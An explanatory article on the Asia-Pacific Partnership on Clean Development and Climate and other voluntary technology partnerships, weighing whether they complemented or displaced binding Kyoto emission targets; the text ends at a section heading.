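# Technology partnerships offered as alternatives to binding climate commitments

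## Binding climate targets and the technology partnerships set beside them

Climate technology partnerships are voluntary agreements in which governments, usually with firms, develop or share cleaner technology. They contain no emission targets or penalties. The United States launched several of them after it rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set legally binding emission targets for industrialized countries only. Australia, which refused to ratify the treaty until December 2007, helped promote the most disputed of them, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate ("the Partnership"), which ran from 2005 to 2011.

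Supporters saw the Partnership as a better route than targets, or a useful addition to them. Some critics saw it as a way to avoid targets, while others saw it only as a symptom of the two governments' earlier refusal to accept them. The disagreement is about cause and effect, and it depends largely on what the climate treaties required of which countries.

### What the two treaties required

The parent treaty is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the UN climate convention), which governments adopted in New York in May 1992 and which took effect in March 1994. Its objective is to stabilize greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate (United Nations, 1992). All members accepted general duties. Industrialized members also agreed to take measures aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but they were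 not obliged to reach that target. The United States missed it. Its emissions in 2000 were 14.1 percent above 1990 levels, according to C2ES, a policy centre then called the Pew Center on Global Climate Change.

The convention also requires its richer members to take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance the transfer of environmentally sound technology to other countries, especially developing ones. Governments could therefore pursue technology cooperation within the treaty system from the start.

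In 1995 the convention's members met in Berlin, judged the industrialized countries' commitments inadequate and opened talks on firmer ones. They agreed that these talks would bring no new commitments for developing countries. Boisson de Chazournes recounts in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that the negotiators began with very different positions. The United States accepted stabilizing emissions in principle but opposed any reduction. European governments favoured cuts of up to 15 percent if the United States made the same cuts. Developing countries demanded strict commitments from rich countries and would accept none themselves.

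The compromise was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which required industrialized members to keep their emissions within fixed amounts, with the aim of cutting the group's total to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012 (United Nations 1997). An annex lists each country's target as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, normally 1990. The targets were 92 for the European Community, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan and Canada, and 108 for Australia. Multiplying a country's percentage by its base-year emissions and then by five gives its allowance for the whole period. A country with a target of 94 that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 could therefore emit 470 million tonnes over the five years, divided among the years as it chose, and could buy more allowances from other countries with targets. China, India and South Korea were not in the annex and had no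 cap.

According to *Kyoto Protocol*, a page on the convention secretariat's website, the convention encouraged industrialized countries to stabilize their emissions, while the Protocol commits them to do so.

The United States had a target under the Protocol, but President George W. Bush's administration rejected the treaty in 2001, and the country never ratified it. Australia's government also refused, although its target let emissions grow to 8 percent above the base year. Australia ratified only in December 2007 and was then bound by its original target. The treaty could still take effect without them because it required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized ones that together accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Other countries met both thresholds, and the Protocol entered into force in February 2005.

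The Kyoto Protocol's targets were binding only in a limited sense, even for countries that ratified it. A compliance committee could declare a country in breach, suspend it from emissions trading and deduct an amount from its allowance for the following period. The deduction mattered only if the country accepted a target for that period, and the Protocol set no targets beyond 2012. Later targets required an amendment, and members had to start considering them by the end of 2005, seven years before the first period ended.

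In Montreal that November and December, one working group took up further targets for industrialized members, and a separate dialogue under the convention dealt with long-term cooperation more broadly. Six governments had announced the Partnership in July. Given this timing, the commitments most plausibly at risk were those for the years after 2012, which nobody had yet negotiated. The timing does not show that the Partnership was meant to influence the talks.

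### Emissions intensity and the American goal of 2002

After rejecting a cap, the Bush administration adopted a goal for emissions intensity, which is emissions per unit of economic output. Total emissions equal intensity multiplied by output, so the total can rise while intensity falls. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and emits 500 million tonnes, or 500 tonnes per million dollars. If output grows by 40 percent over ten years, to $1,400 billion, and intensity falls by 20 percent, to 400 tonnes per million dollars, emissions rise by 12 percent, to 560 million tonnes.

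The American goal was similar. The White House's *President Bush Announces Clear Skies & Global Climate Change Initiatives* (2002) promised an 18 percent cut in greenhouse gas intensity over ten years, from 183 to 151 metric tons per million dollars of output. C2ES calculated that if the country met the goal exactly, total emissions would rise by 12 percent over the decade and end about 30 percent above the 1990 level, whereas the Kyoto target had been 7 percent below that level. The World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, expected a rise of about 14 percent, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

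If emissions rise 12 percent while emissions intensity falls 18 percent, output must grow by roughly 37 percent in ten years, or a little over 3 percent a year. With the same fall in intensity, emissions would hold steady only if growth stayed near 2 percent a year. A strict enough intensity goal can in principle force total emissions down, but this one was close to the existing trend. C2ES noted that American intensity fell by 21 percent in the 1980s and by 16 percent in the 1990s, while total emissions kept growing.

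The White House nevertheless described the goal as comparable to the average progress that Kyoto required of its members. It also said that if the country was off track in 2012 and the science justified more action, further measures might include a "broad, market-based program", which could have meant something like a cap with tradable permits. But it titled the international part of the plan "A Better Alternative to the Kyoto Protocol", and there it promised new technologies and partnerships with the developing world. So the administration was presenting partnerships as part of an alternative to Kyoto more than three years before the Partnership existed. That is good evidence of how it wanted people to see them, but much weaker evidence that any government gave up a target because of them.

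### Four kinds of technology-oriented agreement

Voluntary partnerships are only one kind of technology-oriented agreement. *International Technology-Oriented Agreements to address climate change* (de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2007) defines these as agreements in which countries commit to activities or rules concerning technologies, rather than to quantities of emissions. They fall into four types, which differ considerably in what they require of governments.

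**Knowledge sharing and coordination** require the least from participants. Officials and experts meet, exchange information and sometimes harmonize research plans or measurement standards. For example, bilateral agreements helped other countries adopt Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient appliances, and its testing procedures.

Joint research, development and demonstration requires money. For example, when de Coninck and colleagues wrote, ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, had seven participants and was expected to cost about $12 billion. The European Union, as host, agreed to pay five elevenths, and the other six agreed to pay one eleventh each.

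Technology transfer moves equipment, know-how and finance, mostly from richer countries to poorer ones. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, industrialized countries pledged $2.1 billion between 1991 and 2005 to a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs of compliance.

Technology mandates, standards and incentives require firms to install particular technologies or reward them for doing so. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, required oil tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water so that they would no longer pump oily water into the sea.

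An agreement about technology can be as legally binding as one about emissions. MARPOL's tanker rules are binding, and the ozone fund serves a treaty with binding phase-out duties. The American-led partnerships also dealt with technology, but their terms were voluntary.

The distinction affects whether such an agreement could replace an emission target. De Coninck and colleagues concluded that the first three kinds do little to reduce emissions on their own and work better as complements to emissions policy, though technology transfer with a very large budget might be an exception. They thought only mandates, standards or substantial incentives could replace such policy, sector by sector and generally at a higher cost than a price on emissions. They classed the Partnership, as it stood in January 2007, as knowledge sharing.

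### The forums of 2003 on carbon capture and hydrogen

By then, the United States had been building agreements of the least demanding kind for several years. In 2003 it launched the Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, which dealt with capturing carbon dioxide, mainly from burning fossil fuels, and storing it underground. That same year it launched the International Partnership for the Hydrogen Economy, which dealt with hydrogen and fuel cells. A third agreement, on methane, followed in 2004.

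Ministers and officials signed the carbon forum's charter near Washington in June 2003. Scoop's *Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, June 23-25* reproduces a speech from the day before the signing, in which the speaker presented the forum as a new model, "rooted in seizing possibilities rather than sharing burdens". Burden-sharing was the language of the UN negotiations, as the audience almost certainly knew. Agence Europe (2003) listed thirteen countries and the European Commission as signatories. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, India and Japan later belonged to the Partnership as well. But Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom also signed, and they had Kyoto targets which they had no plan to abandon, so for them joining a technology forum was compatible with accepting a cap.

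The forums placed only slight obligations on their members. Each member of the carbon forum pays its own costs and takes part only as far as its funds and staff allow, according to the Climate Initiatives Platform's *Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum (CSLF)*. Both forums held meetings, circulated research results, published occasional papers and formally recognized existing projects. De Coninck and colleagues observed that a government could comply with the charter by doing little more than sending delegates to meetings twice a year. They thought this helped explain why membership grew so easily, from 13 countries to more than 20.

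The assessment found that neither forum had had a discernible impact on research and development in its field. This was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and it was made less than four years after the launch. The assessment also acknowledges that the effects are difficult to evaluate, and research can take much longer than four years to show results. Still, a large effect seems unlikely, because budgets were very small and members had promised no additional research money.

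### What a claim of displacement has to show

A forum that develops little technology may still matter politically, because a government under pressure to accept a target can point to it as proof of action. The displacement argument rests on this possibility. *Displacement* occurs when a voluntary arrangement makes a binding commitment weaker or later than it would otherwise have been, or prevents it altogether. A *complement* is a voluntary arrangement that leaves binding commitments as likely as before, or makes them more likely or easier to meet. "Binding commitment" here means a state's legal obligation under a treaty, usually a cap on emissions.

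Both definitions depend on a comparison with events that did not happen. De Coninck and colleagues faced a version of this problem with emissions, since nobody can observe how technology would have developed without a given policy. Diplomatic decisions are no easier to assess. A claim of displacement needs evidence on three points and fails if any one of them is unsupported.

1. **A binding commitment was a live prospect.** A partnership cannot displace a target that a government would have refused in any event. For China, India and South Korea the Protocol contained no target for 2008 to 2012, so the only thing to displace was a possible later commitment. Japan and Canada did have targets, and for them the question also takes in how seriously they pursued those targets.

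2. **The partnership changed someone's decision.** That person might be a minister in a member government, a negotiator for another country who lowered a demand, or a legislator who dropped a bill. It is not enough that a partnership and a weak treaty appeared at about the same time. Better evidence would be a position that shifted after the partnership began, or records in which officials gave the partnership as their reason.

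3. **Nothing else explains the change.** Governments had other grounds for avoiding caps, such as the expected cost or the absence of targets for their competitors. If those grounds would have produced the same decision without a partnership, then the partnership was at most a convenient thing to point to.

Anyone who claims that a partnership complements a treaty also needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the partnership, because a treaty that survived alongside it might otherwise have been stronger. Countries could belong to both whether the partnership supported the treaty or weakened it.

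Washington rejected the Protocol in 2001, two years before the carbon and hydrogen forums and four years before the Partnership, so none of these bodies can have caused that decision. They could have helped sustain it by making it politically easier to stay out, or affected what other governments were willing to accept after 2012.

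## How the Asia-Pacific Partnership worked and what it produced

Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Partnership on 28 July 2005 in Vientiane, Laos, during a regional meeting of foreign ministers. President Bush had issued a short statement from the White House a few hours earlier. The United States then let Australia's foreign minister chair the announcement, according to the journalist Graeme Dobell, quoted on the web page *Asia Pacific Partnership*.

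The six countries had enough heavy industry between them for a successful programme to matter. In *Testimony of James L. Connaughton* (2006), the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality told the US Senate that they emitted around half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and produced about 68 percent of its coal, 61 percent of its cement and 54 percent of its steel. His account is detailed, but he was advocating for the Partnership and asking Congress to fund it.

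### A Charter without obligations

Ministers launched the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate in Sydney on 11 and 12 January 2006. They issued a communiqué, a Work Plan and a founding *Charter* (2006), which they described as "non-legally binding".

Under the Charter, each government decided how to take part, including whether to contribute money or staff. Each paid its own costs and could leave on 90 days' notice. Members were to settle intellectual property questions case by case, so each project had to work out who would own or pay for a technology. The Charter set no emission targets, and its only references to greenhouse gases concerned their intensity, as did the American goal of 2002.

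The governments described the Partnership's purposes in the Charter's preamble as "intended to complement but not replace the Kyoto Protocol". Their vision statement of July 2005, annexed to the Charter, has almost the same wording. The Charter's articles contain no procedure for putting this into practice. They do not require a member to report to the UN climate convention, keep an existing target or accept a new one.

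The closest provision is an article under which members act in accordance with the international instruments to which they are parties. This left Japan's Kyoto target in place, but Japan would have kept the target anyway, because a non-binding charter cannot release a state from a treaty. The article added nothing for the United States and Australia, which had not ratified the Protocol. It is good evidence of what the six governments were willing to say about Kyoto in public, but weak evidence of how the Partnership would affect the talks on targets after 2012.

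### The committee and the eight task forces

A Policy and Implementation Committee ran the Partnership. Each country could send up to three representatives, and the committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision. The United States chaired the committee and provided the secretariat, which the Charter calls the Administrative Support Group. Members could move the secretariat at reviews every two years, but the United States was still hosting it in 2009, according to the Partnership's fact sheet.

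Eight task forces, one for each sector, did most of the practical work. Connaughton's testimony includes a chart of who led them and describes what they were doing or planning in September 2006.

| Task force | Chair | Co-chair | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner fossil energy | Australia | China | Workshop on coal gasification and carbon capture |
| Renewable energy and distributed generation | South Korea | Australia | Indian trade delegation to American manufacturers |
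| Power generation and transmission | United States | China | Exchanges between Indian and American utilities |
| Steel | Japan | India | Performance indicators and sharing of good practice |
| Aluminium | Australia | United States | Control of perfluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases from smelters |
| Cement | Japan | None listed | Benchmarks for energy use and emissions |
| Coal mining | United States | India | Handbooks on good practice and a safety workshop |
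| Buildings and appliances | South Korea | United States | Training for building managers in China |

China and India each co-chaired two task forces but chaired none. Most of the early work was meetings, training and measurement, which fits de Coninck and colleagues' classification of the Partnership as a knowledge-sharing agreement.

Each country sent two senior officials and two business leaders to a task force, for a total of about 24 people. At Sydney the American energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, defended this reliance on firms by telling journalists that the people who ran companies had children and grandchildren too and would want the problem dealt with. *Asia Pacific Partnership* also quotes Richard Black of the BBC, who wrote that he had rarely seen a room of reporters so stunned.

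Environmental groups had no guaranteed seats, though the Charter let the committee involve non-governmental organizations "as appropriate". Connaughton said that the American members included non-profit organizations, but he did not name them, so they may have been industry research bodies rather than environmental groups. A coalition of environmental groups from the member countries campaigned from outside, calling on their governments to add mandatory targets and financial incentives for clean technology.

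### How a project came about

In Sydney, ministers asked each task force to review its sector and write an action plan. Under the Asia-Pacific Partnership's Work Plan, each action plan was to identify specific opportunities for cooperation and, "wherever possible, ambitious and realistic goals", and to propose "flagship" projects and indicators of progress. Ministers wanted the plans to reach the committee by mid-2006 if possible, according to the text reproduced in *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2009).

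The task forces first met in Berkeley, California, in April 2006. About 300 officials and business people attended, and they identified several dozen activities in two days of meetings. By September all eight task forces had drafted action plans, which the committee was due to discuss in October on the South Korean island of Jeju. Its agenda also included choosing flagship projects and deciding how members should propose new ones, which was still unsettled nine months after the launch.

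The Charter created no common fund, so a project endorsed by the committee still needed a sponsor to pay for it. The sponsor could be a government, a firm or a development bank. In cement, for example, the Asian Development Bank was working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on pilot projects at Chinese plants. The bank and the EPA planned to install cleaner equipment, measure the savings in energy and carbon dioxide, and find ways to finance more such equipment. The bank was ready to extend the work to other members if it succeeded in China.

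The Partnership's public reporting was looser than its planning. The Charter called for regular assessments of progress, but members did not have to publish measured results or let outsiders check them. They issued communiqués and fact sheets and ran a website. Ministers received an evaluation of the flagship projects when they met in Shanghai in October 2009.

### Money requested and money appropriated

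The Bush administration asked Congress for $52 million for fiscal year 2007: $30 million for the State Department, $15 million for the Department of Energy, $5 million for the EPA and $2 million for the Department of Commerce. Bodman said this would complement the $3 billion the United States spent each year on climate technology, so the request came to less than 2 percent of that spending.

Connaughton argued that $50 million of public money could draw in billions of private dollars, because firms would invest once governments removed obstacles such as tariffs. The State Department would spend its share on work such as improvements at power plants, while the Commerce Department would promote exports of American equipment. Officials already credited the partnership with almost $12 million in projected American exports from a visit by 16 Indian officials and business people in August 2006.

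Congress was less generous than the administration wanted. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares studies for Congress, reported what the agencies received for fiscal year 2008 and what the administration requested for 2009:

| Agency | Enacted for 2008 | Requested for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Up to $32 million | $37 million |
| Department of Energy | $7.5 million | $15 million |
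| Environmental Protection Agency | None | $5 million |
| Department of Commerce | None | $2 million |
| Total | Up to $39.5 million | $59 million |

The State Department's 2008 figure of $32 million is an upper limit because the wording leaves it unclear whether all of it was for the Partnership. For 2009, committees in both chambers rejected the request to fund the Partnership through the Department of Energy, but their bills did not become law, and a stopgap measure held spending at the 2008 level until March 2009. A year earlier, the administration had threatened to veto an appropriations bill, partly because it contained no money for the Partnership.

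Connaughton had thanked senators in 2006 for their "broad bipartisan support", but the appropriations suggest there was little support for funding the Partnership. Congress never gave the EPA any money for it, although the agency led American work on cement and shared the lead on aluminium, buildings and cleaner fossil energy. The EPA presumably paid for this work from other budgets.

Australia pledged A$100 million (then about US$75 million) over five years, though it may have spent a different amount. The pledge came to roughly US$15 million a year, which was less than the American contribution but far more relative to the size of each country's economy.

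Japan had no fixed share to pay. It chaired the steel and cement task forces, and under the Charter it paid its own costs there. In September 2006 Connaughton said that discussions about financial support from Japan and the remaining partners were under way, but he gave no figures.

### Counting the projects

Canada became the seventh member on 15 October 2007, when ministers met in New Delhi and amended the Charter. The committee had discussed admitting other Pacific Rim countries, but only Canada joined. Like Japan, it had a Kyoto target.

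Meanwhile the number of projects grew. The committee had endorsed more than 100 by the end of 2006. In mid-2009 members had about 140 under way and had completed eight. In Shanghai that October, ministers reported that the Partnership had endorsed 175, including 22 flagship projects.

These figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. The number endorsed includes every project the committee ever approved, whether or not work began, while the number under way includes only projects active at the time. The 140 active projects and the eight finished ones add up to 148, which is 27 fewer than the total in Shanghai. Members may have endorsed some of those 27 between the middle of the year and October, and they may have dropped others or not yet started them. The totals don't show how many fell into each group.

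On these figures, members had completed fewer than one in twenty of the projects they had endorsed. That is a low rate after more than three years, though a research project can easily take longer. The count is also a poor measure of output, since a project might be a set of benchmarks, a training course or an expensive demonstration plant.

Some of the work officials described as part of the Partnership had begun elsewhere. Connaughton's account of the fossil energy task force included FutureGen, a $1 billion American plan for a coal-fired power plant with almost no emissions. FutureGen was already part of the US government's coal research programme. India and South Korea had each pledged $10 million to it, but they might have joined without the Partnership.

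The largest deal Connaughton described raises the same difficulty. Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, had a $58 million contract to supply 60 generator sets to a Chinese coal mine. The generators would burn methane that the mine would otherwise release, and officials estimated that this would cut emissions by the equivalent of 4 million tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years. The companies had signed the contract under Methane to Markets, the American-led partnership of 2004. Connaughton presented it as the kind of project the Asia-Pacific Partnership was trying to copy.

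### The work on Indian power plants

The exchanges between Indian and American power companies show how sharing knowledge was supposed to lower emissions. With better maintenance and operation, an inefficient coal plant can burn less fuel for each unit of electricity without being replaced. The owner saves money on fuel, so in principle the improvement needs neither a subsidy nor a cap on emissions.

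According to Connaughton, American officials had demonstrated that simple, inexpensive changes could raise the efficiency of Indian plants by more than 1.5 percent. To spread the methods, American Electric Power, a large US utility, hosted officials and engineers from India's biggest power company, the National Thermal Power Corporation, and showed them where they could improve efficiency. The utility and other American companies then planned meetings and plant visits for September 2006. They expected more than 100 engineers from all the member countries, and government and industry in China and India planned to send some.

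Connaughton projected that repeating the improvements at more than 130 small plants could cut India's emissions by over 100 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and save over $150 million in fuel. The emissions figure is implausibly high. A plant that becomes 1.5 percent more efficient burns about 1.5 percent less coal for the same output. To save 100 million tons that way, the plants would have to emit more than six billion tons a year, several times India's total emissions at the time.

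He may have meant 1.5 percentage points, such as an increase from 30 to 31.5 percent in the share of the coal's energy converted to electricity. Coal use would then fall by nearly 5 percent. But for the claimed saving to be right, the plants would still have to emit about two billion tons a year, which is also more than India's total. The two savings are also inconsistent with each other, because together they imply that coal cost only a few dollars a ton, a fraction of its actual price. The true potential was probably much smaller, though it could still have been worthwhile for the plants' owners.

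In Shanghai three years later, ministers said that the Partnership's projects had helped power plant managers run their plants more efficiently and had trained cement workers to save energy. Both claims are credible, but neither is supported by measured savings. To measure the savings at power plants, someone would have had to compare the participating plants' fuel use per unit of electricity before and after the visits, and then compare the change with that at similar plants whose staff had not taken part.

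The aluminium project began with better data. American smelters had cut their perfluorocarbon emissions per ton of metal by about 77 percent between 1990 and 2004 under a voluntary programme with the EPA. The task force wanted to pass on their methods, and had already held workshops in Beijing and was preparing training in India for 2007. The measured reduction shows that the techniques could work, but it predates the Partnership, whose own contribution would be any later change at smelters in China and India.

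### The total effect on emissions

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the projects' total carbon dioxide savings. The Charter set no baseline for calculating one, and ministers requested separate indicators of progress for each sector.

The nearest thing to an estimate of the Partnership's effect on emissions is the economic modelling that the Australian government commissioned for the Sydney meeting. Black reported that the modelling found global emissions would double over the following 50 years even if all the Partnership's projects succeeded. That finding compares future emissions with those of 2006, whereas the Partnership's effect is the difference between emissions with it and without it, which could be large even if the total rises. The modelling also cannot show what the projects achieved, because ministers received it three months before the task forces first met.

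An early critique, *First progress report on the Asia-Pacific partnership on clean development and climate*, found that the Sydney meeting did not contribute significantly to dealing with climate change, though it acknowledged that the members might do more later. This assessment was fair because the meeting produced no funded projects with measurable goals, but it was made too early to cover the partnership's later work.

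The Partnership's total effect would be hard to calculate even with good data from the plants. China had its own goal of using 20 percent less energy per unit of output in 2010 than in 2005, and Connaughton said that the Partnership would help China meet it. If a Chinese cement works saved energy in those years, the cause might have been the government's goal, the price of coal or a visit from Japanese engineers. Crediting the whole saving to the Partnership would overstate its effect. But if a method spread to factories outside the projects, the savings there would not appear in the projects' figures.

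The partnership's budgets and the kinds of work it did suggest a small effect overall, although some inexpensive training may have produced large savings at particular plants.

### Closure in 2011

By the time of the Shanghai meeting, the United States had begun moving its technology diplomacy elsewhere. In July 2009, six months after President Barack Obama took office, leaders of 17 major economies announced a Global Partnership to speed the spread of clean energy technology. They were also preparing action plans for eight technologies, according to *Financial Resources and Technology Transfer*, a chapter of the US government's 2010 climate report. The new group included the European Union and large developing countries, such as Brazil, that had never belonged to the Asia-Pacific Partnership.

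Much larger sums went through other channels. In 2008 the Bush administration pledged $2 billion to the Clean Technology Fund, which the World Bank manages, and asked Congress for a first payment of $400 million, nearly seven times its request for the Partnership for the same year. *The Global Climate Change Initiative (GCCI)* (Lattanzio 2011) reported that the budget for the main American programmes for climate assistance to developing countries rose from $323 million in fiscal year 2009 to just over $1 billion in 2010. The United States delivered much of its clean energy assistance through multilateral funds like the Clean Technology Fund.

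The Charter set no end date, but the members formally ended the Partnership on 5 April 2011. The growth of other forums and funds is a likely reason, though the evidence for this is mainly the timing. Members cancelled many of the unfinished projects, while some continued individually. The press hardly reported the closure.

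## The case for technology cooperation, instead of targets or beside them

The Partnership had small budgets and published no measured savings, but the idea behind it could still have been sound. Some defenders of the idea thought technology cooperation should replace emission targets, because Kyoto was badly designed and a stricter version would also fail. Others wanted both, because targets and technology agreements solve different problems.

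The American and Australian governments presented the Asia-Pacific Partnership both as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol and as an addition to it. *U.S. unveils Kyoto alternative plan* (UPI, 2005) quotes the US deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, as saying at the announcement, "We are not detracting from Kyoto in any way at all." Other American officials contrasted the agreement with Kyoto's "broad international commitments that lack a program of action". *International climate policy and the Asia Pacific Partnership* (MacGill, Outhred and Passey, 2006) quotes Australia's prime minister, John Howard, as saying that the Partnership's "fairness and effectiveness" would be "superior to the Kyoto Protocol". But at the Sydney launch, in his *Address to the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006), Howard called it an "augmenter" of the Kyoto process and not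 a competitor. Neither government intended to ratify the Protocol at the time, so they could call the Partnership an addition to it without taking on any new obligations.

### The argument that Kyoto was the wrong design

Howard told the ministers in Sydney that experience had shown "setting arbitrary targets does not result in achievable, practical solutions". He argued that societies would not choose lower emissions over economic growth, and that poor countries needed growth to escape poverty, so governments had to find technologies that allowed both growth and lower emissions.

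The experience he had in mind may have been that of the 1992 convention, which aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It can hardly have been that of Kyoto's targets, which applied only from 2008. Between 1990 and 2000, emissions rose by 11 percent in Japan, 18 percent in Australia and 20 percent in Canada, according to MacGill and colleagues. But the convention's aim was not binding, so its failure supports the case for binding targets at least as much as the case against them.

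Aynsley Kellow, a political scientist at the University of Tasmania, made a more careful case. Kellow (2010), in *Is the Asia-Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?*, wrote that the Protocol had failed "horizontally", because important countries made no commitments, and "vertically", because countries that did make them had not delivered. In an earlier article, *A new process for negotiating multilateral environmental agreements?*, he noted that China and India had signalled that they were unwilling to accept binding cuts in any extension of Kyoto. Much of the future growth in emissions would come from these countries, so if they held to that position, each new round of targets would cover a smaller share of global emissions.

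Kellow thought the Partnership was a useful way forward because its seven members produced more than half of global emissions and were few enough to come to understand one another. He argued that the number of countries in the UN talks slowed them down and pushed agreements towards the lowest common denominator. He also credited the Partnership with preparing the way for the meetings of 17 major economies that Bush began and Obama continued.

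Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics and Steve Rayner of Oxford University put the case against Kyoto at greater length in two 2007 pieces, first *Time to ditch Kyoto* in *Nature* and then an essay, *The Wrong Trousers*. They regarded climate change as urgent but objected that Kyoto's drafters had copied treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons. Those treaties dealt with complicated but well-defined problems, whereas emissions come from almost all economic activity.

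Much of their evidence concerns enforcement. Kyoto let countries trade allowances, and trade depends on someone enforcing the contracts. The United States had a successful market in sulphur dioxide permits, but it operated under a single national authority. Under Kyoto, a country could sell its spare allowances and later exceed its own limit, and the other members would be able to do little about it. In the European Union's carbon market, which opened before Kyoto's targets applied, governments gave their industries free permits for more carbon than those industries emitted, and the price fell from over 30 euros a ton to 20 cents.

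Prins and Rayner also attacked the Clean Development Mechanism, through which countries with Kyoto targets could pay for cuts in developing countries and count them as their own. Almost two-thirds of the payments due up to 2012 were for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories release as waste. By one estimate they cite, destroying the gas cost $31 million a year, while the factories stood to receive $800 million. Not all of these defects follow from having binding targets, because governments could issue fewer permits and the members could exclude a gas from the scheme.

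Prins and Rayner's most direct argument about technology concerns timing. Government spending on energy research had fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1980, and Europe alone needed to replace more than 200,000 megawatts of generating capacity by 2020. If clean plants were still too expensive when the old ones wore out, companies would build new fossil-fuel plants that might run for 50 years. Prins and Rayner did not expect carbon prices to rise high enough to prompt the necessary inventions in time. They wanted the leading economies to spend as much on energy research as on military research, or about $80 billion a year for the United States. This would not need a global treaty, because ten countries already did 98 percent of the world's energy research.

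They mentioned the Partnership only briefly, writing that its defect was that it dealt with technology transfer alone, and that "its obvious virtue is that it does at least that". The Bush administration's first budget request for it, $52 million, was less than a thousandth of the sum they had in mind. *The Asia Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate (AP6)* similarly concludes that the Partnership held promise for technology transfer but would remain a distraction without a massive increase in project funding. So the best argument for putting technology first supports a programme far larger than the one that existed.

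### What a small group of large emitters could agree on

Fewer than twenty countries produce about 80 percent of the world's emissions, and Prins and Rayner concluded that diplomats should concentrate on those countries because the other 150 "only get in the way". In *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto*, a hostile response to their *Nature* article, John Q (2007) told readers short of time that they need only read the passage containing this argument.

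The argument treats how many countries negotiate and what they promise as a single choice, but they are separate. Twenty large emitters could negotiate binding caps among themselves, and 190 countries could sign a voluntary technology pact. A small group may well reach agreement faster, but that is no reason for the agreement to be voluntary. Prins and Rayner partly accepted this. They supported caps with tradable permits if countries or regions built the markets first and linked them later.

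The case for voluntary cooperation therefore depends more on self-interest. A more efficient power plant saves fuel, and a country that burns less coal has cleaner air. Ford, Matysek and colleagues (2006), in *Perspectives on international climate policy*, argued that most developing countries would put growth and poverty ahead of climate change for some time, so an agreement had to offer them something they already wanted. In their most ambitious technology scenario, oil use in 2050 was 23 percent lower in China and 24 percent lower in India than it would otherwise have been, which both governments had reason to want whatever their views on climate change.

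Companies have no financial reason to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves. A coal plant that captures its carbon dioxide is more expensive to build and uses more fuel, and its owner gains nothing from the cleaner atmosphere. Even if the capture equipment were cheaper, the owner would still need a payment or a legal requirement to install it.

### The modelling released in Sydney

The modelling that the Australian government commissioned for the Sydney meeting came from the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics (ABARE), a government research agency. Fisher and colleagues published it as *Technological development and economic growth* on the day of the launch. MacGill and colleagues describe its three scenarios:

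- The Partnership's members develop and share more efficient technology in electricity, transport and heavy industry.
- They do the same, and also fit carbon capture to every new coal and gas power plant. The United States, Australia and Japan start doing so in 2015, and the other three members in 2020.
- The efficient technology spreads to the whole world, while carbon capture stays within the Partnership.

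Without new climate policies, global emissions would roughly triple by 2050. In all three scenarios they would still more than double.

Ministers preferred to compare the results with the baseline. Howard said that technology could put the partners' emissions almost 20 percent below it by 2050 and reduce the world's cumulative emissions by about 13 percent. *Pact 'will not reduce emissions'* (Black, 2006) reports that his foreign minister, Alexander Downer, gave a figure of 30 percent for the partners on the same day. The two may have been quoting different scenarios, or Howard's 20 percent may have been a cumulative saving, like his global figure, and so smaller than the saving in the final year.

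A month later, Ford and colleagues at ABARE, including Fisher, presented results from the same model at a conference and added a comparison with Kyoto. The table gives their global figures. The changes since 2001 in the second and third rows are calculated from their other numbers.

| Scenario | Emissions in 2050 against the baseline | Emissions in 2050 against 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no new climate policy | – | About 160 percent higher |
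| "Kyoto forever", with the first targets unchanged until 2050 | 4 percent lower | About 150 percent higher |
| Efficient technology worldwide, with carbon capture in the Partnership | 23 percent lower | About 100 percent higher |

The comparison in which technology looks almost six times as effective as Kyoto is uneven. In the Kyoto scenario, the United States and Australia stay out, developing countries never accept targets, and countries with targets never tighten them. Ford and colleagues called even this scenario "highly optimistic" because they doubted that members would agree to such strict targets again. But they assumed that technology cooperation would succeed.

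MacGill and colleagues mainly criticised the launch study for assuming technical progress without explaining what funding or policies would enable the Partnership to bring it about. ABARE's economists had to assume this progress because their model could not represent how innovation happens. The study therefore estimates what better technology would be worth if it arrived, but gives no evidence that a voluntary partnership would deliver it.

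Carbon capture provided about 22 percent of the total savings in Ford and colleagues' most ambitious scenario. MacGill and colleagues thought that power companies would adopt it widely only if avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide was worth at least $25 to $30 to them, and they called the 2015 starting date "heroic". They were right about the date, as hardly any of the coal and gas plants built in these countries since then capture their carbon dioxide. To make every new plant do so, governments would have needed a mandate, a large subsidy or a price on emissions. The Partnership's Charter included none of these, so part of the benefit that ministers credited to voluntary cooperation depended on compulsion or very large public spending.

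### Two market failures and two instruments

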